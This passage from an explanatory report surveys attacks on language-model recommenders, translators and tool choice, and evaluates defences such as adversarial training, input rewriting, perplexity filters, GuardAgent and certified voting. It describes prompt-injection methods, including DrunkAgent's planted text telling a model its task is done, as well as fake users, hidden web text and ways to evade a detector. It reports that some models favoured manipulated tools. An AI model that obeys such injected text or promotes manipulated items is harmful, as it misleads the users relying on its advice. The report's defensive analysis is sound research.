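| **A stays honest** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **A attacks** | 80, 20 | 40, 40 |

If both sellers attack, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both lose sales because some shoppers stop using a chatbot that gives them poor advice. But A still sells more by attacking, whatever B does (80 instead of 50 if B doesn't attack, and 40 instead of 20 if B does), and the same is true for B. Both therefore attack and sell 40 each instead of 50, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. The poor advice also harms shoppers, who had no part in the decision.

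Wang and colleagues ran a small test of such a contest with eight tools that tell the time. They manipulated the names or descriptions of six and left the other two honest. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini always chose an honest tool, GPT-4o always chose one with exaggerated advertising, and Qwen3 always chose the one that called itself the best. So for three of the five models, manipulation gave a tool no advantage when most of its competitors were also manipulated, contrary to the table's prediction.

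The researchers suggest that so many manipulative descriptions made the models more cautious. This is possible, but the test covered only one kind of tool, and each model made the same choice every time, so the test provides only about one observation per model. It also didn't measure whether the tools' users received worse service.

Rank Anything First has a related weakness. It sometimes added nearly the same phrases to the descriptions of different products, such as an espresso machine and a cappuccino maker. If rival sellers all used it, their descriptions might become too similar for any of them to benefit.

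### Attacks on a recommender's notes

Some agent recommenders keep written notes on each item. The notes start from the item's description, but the language model rewrites them as users interact with the item, so a seller's promotional wording may disappear.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Get the Agents Drunk*, designed an attack called DrunkAgent to stop the model from revising its notes. It adds two pieces of text to a product's description. The first promotes the product, and the second is a prompt injection that tells the model its task is finished and that it should output only the promotional text. This resembles the task-switching attacks on translators, but the aim is different.

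The attack starts with ten versions of the promotional text, written by GPT-4. A surrogate recommender built on Llama 3 estimates how likely each version is to put the target ahead of popular products. Over 20 rounds, the attack keeps the best five versions, exchanges passages between the others and has GPT-4 smooth out the results.

The researchers tested DrunkAgent on three recommenders that used GPT-3.5 to rank ten products for each user. Across three product categories, the target product came first for 1% to 5% of users without the attack and for 13% to 49% with it. In one test with CDs, the share rose from 5% to 40%, but the target was in the top three for only 43% of users, so the attack achieved little for most people. These results contradict the paper's statement that DrunkAgent "always pushes the target items to the first" place.

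The attack's success depends on the products and the setup. Hao and colleagues repeated the attack with GPT-4o mini and 100 candidates per user. On one of the same recommenders, the CDs that DrunkAgent promoted reached the top 20 for only 1% of users, although a random order would put them there about 20% of the time. Promoted musical instruments reached the top 20 for 59% of users.

Their own attack, VirusCascade, contains no instructions to the recommending model. It uses a language model to identify why popular products appeal to people, then rewrites the target's description around those reasons. It also adds five fake users to 100 real ones. Each fake user interacts with at most six items, moving in plausible steps from popular products to the target, so that the recommender's notes link the target to those products.

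With CDs and films, the target reached the top 20 for an average of 38% of users, about twice the rate expected by chance. It reached the top ten for about 12%, barely more than the 10% expected by chance. The targets were rarely bought products that may have started far below these levels, but the study doesn't report how often they ranked this high without an attack. Both parts of the attack seem necessary. In one test with CDs, the complete attack put the target in the top 20 for 37% of users, compared with 13% when the fake users behaved randomly and 7% when the description stayed the same.

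### What lasts beyond one answer?

A chatbot without memory handles each request separately, so a shop can end an attack by deleting the added text. If a recommender keeps notes between requests and the text has influenced them, deleting the text might not be enough.

To find out how long a planted claim survives, Hao and colleagues put four unusual phrases into the notes of an artificial user, which they removed after one round of interactions. After five rounds, the phrases had reached the notes of 38% of the 100 real users. The recommender rewrites a user's recent notes every round, so a phrase survives only if the model writes it again. The table follows the users whose notes had taken up at least one phrase.

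| Rounds since the phrase first appeared | Average number of users observed | Still had a phrase in their notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 78.0% |
| 2 | 29 | 81.7% |
| 3 | 18 | 79.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 81.6% |

In a comparison run without the artificial user, the phrases appeared only 2% of the time. This is good evidence that a claim can persist for up to three rounds, but the last row includes too few users to be reliable.

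The claim also spread to other users' notes. Of the users who had an item in common with the artificial user, 34% ended up with notes that reflected the claim, compared with 26% of users connected through one other person and 7% of everyone else. When the artificial user interacted with the same items but its notes didn't contain the claim, no other user's notes reflected it.

However, a real attacker couldn't write directly into a user's notes as the researchers did. A longer test of VirusCascade itself ran the recommender for 20 rounds, with the fake users active only in the initial phase. The target's exposure declined but remained measurable. Its altered description was probably still in place, so some of this exposure may have come from the description rather than the notes.

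The attack was also much weaker when there were more real users. With five fake users and 100 real ones, it put the target CDs in the top 20 for an average of 46% of users across the three recommenders. With 500 real users, the average fell to 12%.

### How close are these tests to a real assistant?

All of these results come from controlled experiments. Kumar and Lakkaraju used fictional coffee machines, and Hao and colleagues ran their recommenders on a local copy of Amazon review data. The tool experiments came closest to ordinary use because they ran commercial models in Cline, a publicly available coding assistant, but the researchers still created the competing tools by paraphrasing descriptions. None of the experiments measured effects on sales or recommendations in a working shop, so they can't show how often sellers try such attacks or how much they gain.

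A seller would also have to get the product into the prompt. A shop with millions of products can't include them all, so it first retrieves a few candidates, and Kumar and Lakkaraju assumed that the target was among them. If a product is retrieved for 5% of relevant requests and the attack then puts it first 40% of the time, it comes first for only 2% of those requests. The added text might even make retrieval less likely, just as words of praise lowered some products' exposure in Recformer.

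A real attacker may have an easier task than these experiments suggest, because the text can be hidden from shoppers. Wang and colleagues, in their work on tools, cite a 2024 study by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr of language models that search the web, in which attackers hid instructions in web pages by making the text the same color as the background. Shoppers can't see such text, so it doesn't have to read naturally to escape their notice, but software that checks the page's contents could still find it.

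## Do defences built for classifiers carry over?

Most defences against adversarial text were first developed for classifiers, where each input has one right label from a short list. A developer adapting one to a translation system or a recommender has to decide what counts as the right output after an attack, and this often makes the defence weaker or means it needs more resources.

### Training on attacked sentences

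In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. With a classifier, the developer can reuse the original label as the right answer. For example, if an attack replaces "perfect" with "spotless" in a positive film review, the review is still positive.

A translation model learns from reference translations, and a small edit to the source can make the reference wrong. Suppose a French sentence says that a train leaves on Monday, and the attack changes "lundi" to "mardi" (Tuesday). If the developer trains on the edited sentence but keeps the old reference, the model learns to translate "mardi" as "Monday". Xu and colleagues' poisoner had to get this kind of false pair past a filter. The same edit would not harm a topic classifier, because the sentence is still about trains and its label stays correct.

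Michel and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained word-based LSTM translators to minimize

(1 − α) · loss(x, y) + α · loss(x′, y),

where x is the original sentence, x′ the attacked one and y the same reference in both terms. With α = 1, the model sees only attacked sentences. Each attack changed three words, all chosen from a single gradient calculation, so training took less than twice as long as usual. One version allowed any replacement word. The other only swapped letters, which usually leaves the reference correct. The last two columns show how much of its chrF score each model lost when attacked with letter swaps.

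| Training | α | Clean chrF, Czech | Clean chrF, French | Loss under attack, Czech | Loss under attack, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 44.21 | 55.67 | 24.1% | 23.6% |
| Any replacement | 1 | 41.38 | 53.39 | 26.0% | 25.7% |
| Any replacement | 0.5 | 43.68 | 55.55 | 26.5% | 24.9% |
| Letter swaps | 1 | 43.74 | 55.60 | 16.5% | 15.7% |
| Letter swaps | 0.5 | 44.57 | 55.88 | 20.4% | 16.1% |

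Training on a mixture of clean and letter-swapped sentences reduced the damage by about a third for French and 15% for Czech, without lowering scores on clean text in either language. Training with unrestricted replacements made the models slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps than ordinary training did. With α = 1, it also lowered scores on clean text by more than two points, which Michel and colleagues attribute to reference translations that no longer matched the altered sentences.

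The successful training used letter swaps, and the researchers reported improved robustness only against that attack, so the result doesn't show whether the models would resist synonym substitutions or a keyword attack. The word-based models may mainly have learned to guess unknown words from context.

*Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out that BLEU on noisy text reflects both how well a model translates and how robust it is, so a better translator can look more robust than it is. If noise lowers one model's score from 40 to 30 and another's from 30 to 27, the first still has the higher score, but it has lost 25% and the second only 10%. The paper therefore proposes measuring the relative change in quality, as well as how consistent the translations of clean and noisy input are, which needs no reference translation. Consistency is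 a sensible goal for typos, but it would penalize a model that correctly changed its translation when "Monday" in the source became "Tuesday".

Peters and Martins' tests with typos suggest that a developer may gain more robustness from a newer model than from adversarial training. Tuning a language model on translations also makes it less likely to follow injected instructions.

### Correcting or rewriting the input

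Another defence leaves the model unchanged and cleans the input text first. Spelling correction works well if the attack consists of typos and the corrector's own mistakes do little harm. The second condition is easier to meet with a classifier than with a translation system. A corrector that wrongly changes one word in 200, perhaps by turning a rare surname into a common noun, will damage about 10% of 20-word sentences (1 − 0.995²⁰). Most of these mistakes wouldn't change a topic or sentiment label, but nearly all would put a wrong word in a translation.

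Zhang and colleagues tried a broader form of cleaning on the product titles they had attacked. They asked GPT-3.5 to correct possible errors in grammar, spelling and word choice, then gave the corrected titles to Recformer. The middle columns show the exposure of beauty products, which was 0.46% before the attacks. The last column gives the range across the three datasets, calculated from the published exposures.

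| Attack | Exposure after attack | Exposure after rewriting | Share of the attack's gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 2.13% | 0.59% | 90–94% |
| PuncAttack (punctuation) | 1.65% | 0.60% | 77–88% |
| BertAttack (word swaps) | 2.71% | 2.04% | 24–29% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 2.84% | 2.01% | 3–35% |

The rewriting model could recognize a misspelled word or a stray hyphen as an error, but not "Nourishment" in the name of a hair conditioner, because the word is correct English and suits the product. On sports products, rewriting removed only 3% of TextFooler's gain.

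The recommender's overall accuracy barely changed, but these tests rewrote only the attacked titles, a tenth of the catalog. A platform doesn't know which titles have been attacked, so it would have to rewrite all of them, including brand names with deliberately odd spellings. When Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT make legitimate titles more attractive, average exposure rose by up to 27%. Asking only for corrections should change titles less, but it could still move legitimate products up or down in the rankings.

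Paraphrasing goes further and rewords the whole text. This might disrupt an attack that depends on particular words, and a paraphrased film review would normally keep its label. Translation requires a much closer paraphrase, because any change in emphasis, tense or formality carries over into the output. A faithful paraphrase would also preserve an injected instruction, because the instruction is part of the text's meaning.

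### Why a fluency filter passes the most polished text

Instead of repairing suspicious text, a platform can reject it. A fluency filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. It should catch the strings of word fragments that Kumar and Lakkaraju added to product descriptions. It does much worse with reworded titles, as Zhang and colleagues' average perplexities suggest:

| Title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
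|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,159 | 612 | 4,060 |
| ChatGPT rewrite | 1,771 | 502 | 1,967 |
| TextFooler | 2,071 | 961 | 3,702 |
| PuncAttack | 2,411 | 1,018 | 3,748 |
| Added praise | 4,377 | 1,190 | 7,874 |
| BertAttack | 7,760 | 1,764 | 10,363 |

An unaltered product title is usually a string of brand names, sizes and nouns, so it has a high perplexity. ChatGPT uses words that language models tend to rate as likely, and its rewrites have lower perplexity than the sellers' own titles. TextFooler's titles were also more fluent than the originals in two of the three datasets. Going by these averages, a perplexity filter could block titles with added praise, which gained no exposure in Recformer, and still pass TextFooler's, which gained the most.

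Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027), in *GuardAgent*, later found the same weakness with a newer language model as the filter. With the threshold set to flag less than 1% of honest texts, the filter caught 2% of the manipulated texts on Amazon and 1% on Yelp.

Requiring fluent input is even less suitable for a translator. A spam filter can reject a garbled message with little harm, but people have good reasons to translate badly written messages. Attackers can also optimize their sentences to pass a fluency check, as TransFool and TWGA already do by penalizing unnatural sentences.

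### Can a language model recognize hostile promotion?

GuardAgent, which will be presented at a conference in February 2027, uses a language model to look for signs of manipulation beyond poor fluency. Its threat model is a seller who can edit a product's title or description, see public data and query the recommender, but can't see the recommender's parameters or architecture.

The detector uses a language model that learns from pairs of texts, one manipulated and one not. The model tries to pick the manipulated text and explains its choice. After every three mistakes, it compares the texts it got wrong, looks for cues it missed or overrated, and revises a written list of rules. When it checks a new title, it receives these rules and the three most similar training examples, and returns a verdict with reasons that a person can read.

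The researchers tested the detector on musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from Yelp, using the four attacks from the rewriting experiment, plus added praise and ChatGPT rewrites. They trained it on 70% of the texts and tested it on the rest. In this table, the false alarm rate is the share of honest texts that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Caught, Amazon | False alarms, Amazon | Caught, Yelp | False alarms, Yelp |
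|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with instructions only | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned as a classifier | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| Language model with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

GuardAgent did best overall, although most of its improvement over instructions alone came from showing the model similar examples. It was weakest against word swaps, especially on Yelp, where business names vary so much that an odd word is not a reliable sign of an attack.

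The false alarm rates look low partly because half of the test texts were manipulated. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 titles, 100 of them manipulated. At the Amazon rates, GuardAgent would catch 88 of them and wrongly flag 297 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about three quarters of its alarms would be false. At the Yelp rates, it would catch 68 and wrongly flag 99. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions, which these figures suggest would be a lot of work.

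The label "manipulated" also covers rewrites that an honest seller might make, because the test counts every ChatGPT rewrite that raised a product's rank as an attack. The comparison texts were the original titles, so the false alarm rate doesn't show how often GuardAgent would flag an honest seller who had polished a title. Because the label depends partly on whether the recommender ranked the product higher, the task is less clear than spam filtering, where the label describes what the message is for.

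To test GuardAgent on an unfamiliar attack, the researchers trained it on the six other methods and then tried DrunkAgent, which attacks recommenders' written notes. GuardAgent caught every case with almost no false alarms. The published example of DrunkAgent contains rows of exclamation marks, text in capitals and an open order to ignore instructions, which makes the result less impressive. DrunkAgent also comes from a team with the same lead author, so it isn't an independent challenge.

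None of the attacks tried to evade GuardAgent. An attacker with access to a similar detector could generate many descriptions, discard any that the detector flagged and keep the highest-ranked of the rest. RAGAN similarly balances promotion against detection for fake profiles. Until someone tries this, the detection rates apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

In their 2026 survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues describe two related detectors. RewriteDetection splits an item's text in two and has a language model judge whether someone has maliciously modified part of it. P-Scanner is a language model fine-tuned on poisoned titles, which another program generates to make the training data more varied.

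### Diluting poisoned data

For a recommender, a developer can try to find fake users before they influence training. LoRec, also described in the survey, uses a language model to estimate how suspicious each user's behavior looks and gives suspicious users less weight in training. An honest user who is wrongly flagged loses some influence but isn't removed. Detection is harder against AgentSA, whose fake users behave consistently.

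Developers of translation systems can't easily score each training sentence for signs of poisoning. In their 2021 study of back-translation, Wang and colleagues considered using a sentiment analyzer, a language model or a grammar checker to find poisoned sentences, but doubted that any of them would be precise enough, especially when the developer doesn't know which name or phrase is under attack. They instead repeated the clean translated pairs during training, so that the model would rely less on single-language text from the web.

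On Wang and colleagues' large system, repeating the clean pairs eight times cut the poisoned share of the training examples to about 0.002%. This stopped the injection attack, but the smuggling attack still worked almost half the time. On the small system, enough repetition to give partial protection lowered the BLEU score by more than two points. They attribute this drop mainly to a mismatch in subject matter, because the clean pairs came from talks and the test sentences from news. Dropping the web text entirely would have been worse, with a BLEU score of 18.9 instead of about 23.

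This defence assumes that the translated pairs are trustworthy. If an attacker has planted false pairs among them, as Xu and colleagues did, the defence repeats those too. Wang and colleagues expect fine-tuning on a small, carefully checked collection to be a better compromise. Such fine-tuning removed most of the attack's effect in Xu and colleagues' experiments, but it requires someone to check the collection in both languages.

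### Misleading a copy

A provider may also want to stop attackers from copying its system and using the copy to develop attacks. Wallace and colleagues proposed altering the service's translations to mislead models trained on them. This made the copies worse and the attacks less successful, but it slowed the service and lowered its BLEU score.

A provider can alter its model's outputs to mislead anyone trying to copy it. This is easier for a translation system than for a classifier that returns only labels, because the translation system can choose a different but acceptable wording, while the classifier would have to give a wrong label. However, a provider usually can't tell a copier from a customer, so everyone gets the altered translations.

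### What would a guarantee have to promise?

All these defences have to be tested against particular attacks, and a new attack may get past them. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit. For a text classifier f and a sentence w, *CluCERT* (2025) defines it as a number d such that

f(w′) = f(w) for every w′ that differs from w in at most d words.

Taken literally, this guarantee also covers replacing "perfect" with "terrible", which should change the label. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) limits the guarantee to synonyms. Its method classifies many randomly reworded versions of a review and takes a majority vote. An attacked review shares many of its possible rewordings with the original, so the attack can change only a limited share of the votes. If 90% of the versions are classified as positive and no permitted attack can affect more than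 30% of them, at least 60% will still be positive after an attack. Ye and colleagues obtained such guarantees for BERT on film and product reviews.

Voting across thousands of reworded versions of an input works for classifiers because there are only a few possible labels. A translation system might produce a different correct translation for each version, so none would have a majority. Requiring the output to stay the same would also be wrong, because a translation ought to reflect changes in wording. A useful guarantee would have to specify which edits preserve meaning and what must remain true of the output, for instance that a dose is still correct or that no threat appears.

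Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, make a similar distinction for poisoned training data. Stability means an attacker can't change any token of the output. Validity means an attacker can't cause a particular harmful output, though they may still cause harmless changes.

Some defences for translation build on a method for classifiers that divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. One poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on its part. Suppose 100 models translate a word, with 61 votes for "help", 24 for "assist" and 15 for other words, none of them "stop". If an attacker switches 18 votes from "help" to "assist", "help" still wins by 43 to 42. Switching a 19th makes "assist" win, so the output is stable (it stays the same) against up to 18 poisoned examples.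 But "assist" is harmless, and the attacker has to corrupt 31 models to make "stop" win, so the output is valid (it isn't harmful) against up to 30.

Guaranteeing a whole sentence is harder than guaranteeing one word, because the guarantee for the tenth token holds only if the first nine are unchanged, and an attacker may be able to change one of them. Ghitu and Wicker extend the calculation to whole sequences. They report stability over eight tokens for a model trained on human preferences. In other tests, they certified more than 90% of outputs as valid over 20 tokens or more against nine poisoned examples. They didn't test translation, but validity looks like the more practical goal there because most sentences are longer than eight tokens.

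The protection is still small compared with known attacks. Xu and colleagues needed only 16 false pairs to change how a small system translated a rare phrase, and used thousands for a common one. A vote needs at least 2k + 1 models to guarantee safety against k poisoned examples, so protection against 250 would take at least 501 models, and every one would have to run for each translation. Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that speed is an unsolved problem. Their guarantees also don't cover attacks that edit the source sentence, such as Seq2Sick, because those attacks don't change the training data.

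Xiang and colleagues (2024) developed a defence that offers guarantees when an attacker corrupts some of the documents a language model retrieves. Their defence processes each document separately and combines the results, so the other documents can outweigh a hostile one. A translation system usually has only one source text, so it has no other documents to compensate for a corrupted input.

For recommenders, *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that at least r of the N items on a user's list will stay there if an attacker adds up to e fake users, whatever ratings those users give. PORE trains many recommenders on small random groups of users and recommends the items these recommenders choose most often. With 1,000 real users and 10 fake ones, about 60% of random groups of 50 contain no fake users, compared with only 0.1% of groups of 500. The groups therefore have to be small,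 although a recommender learns less from fewer users.

Jia and colleagues also adapted an existing guarantee for classifiers to recommendation, and PORE did substantially better than this adapted version on three sets of film ratings. Without an attack, PORE's recommendations were about as good as those of an ordinary system. So a vote among models can work for lists, provided that the guarantee covers the whole list rather than treating each item as a separate label.

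PORE protects against attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general, while a seller usually wants to promote a particular item. If PORE guarantees 40 of the 50 places on a list, the seller needs only one of the other ten. A guarantee against promotion would have to prevent a given item from entering a user's list, or limit the share of users who are shown it, however the fake users behave. For a seller who rewrites a title, it would also need a definition of which rewordings count as an attack.
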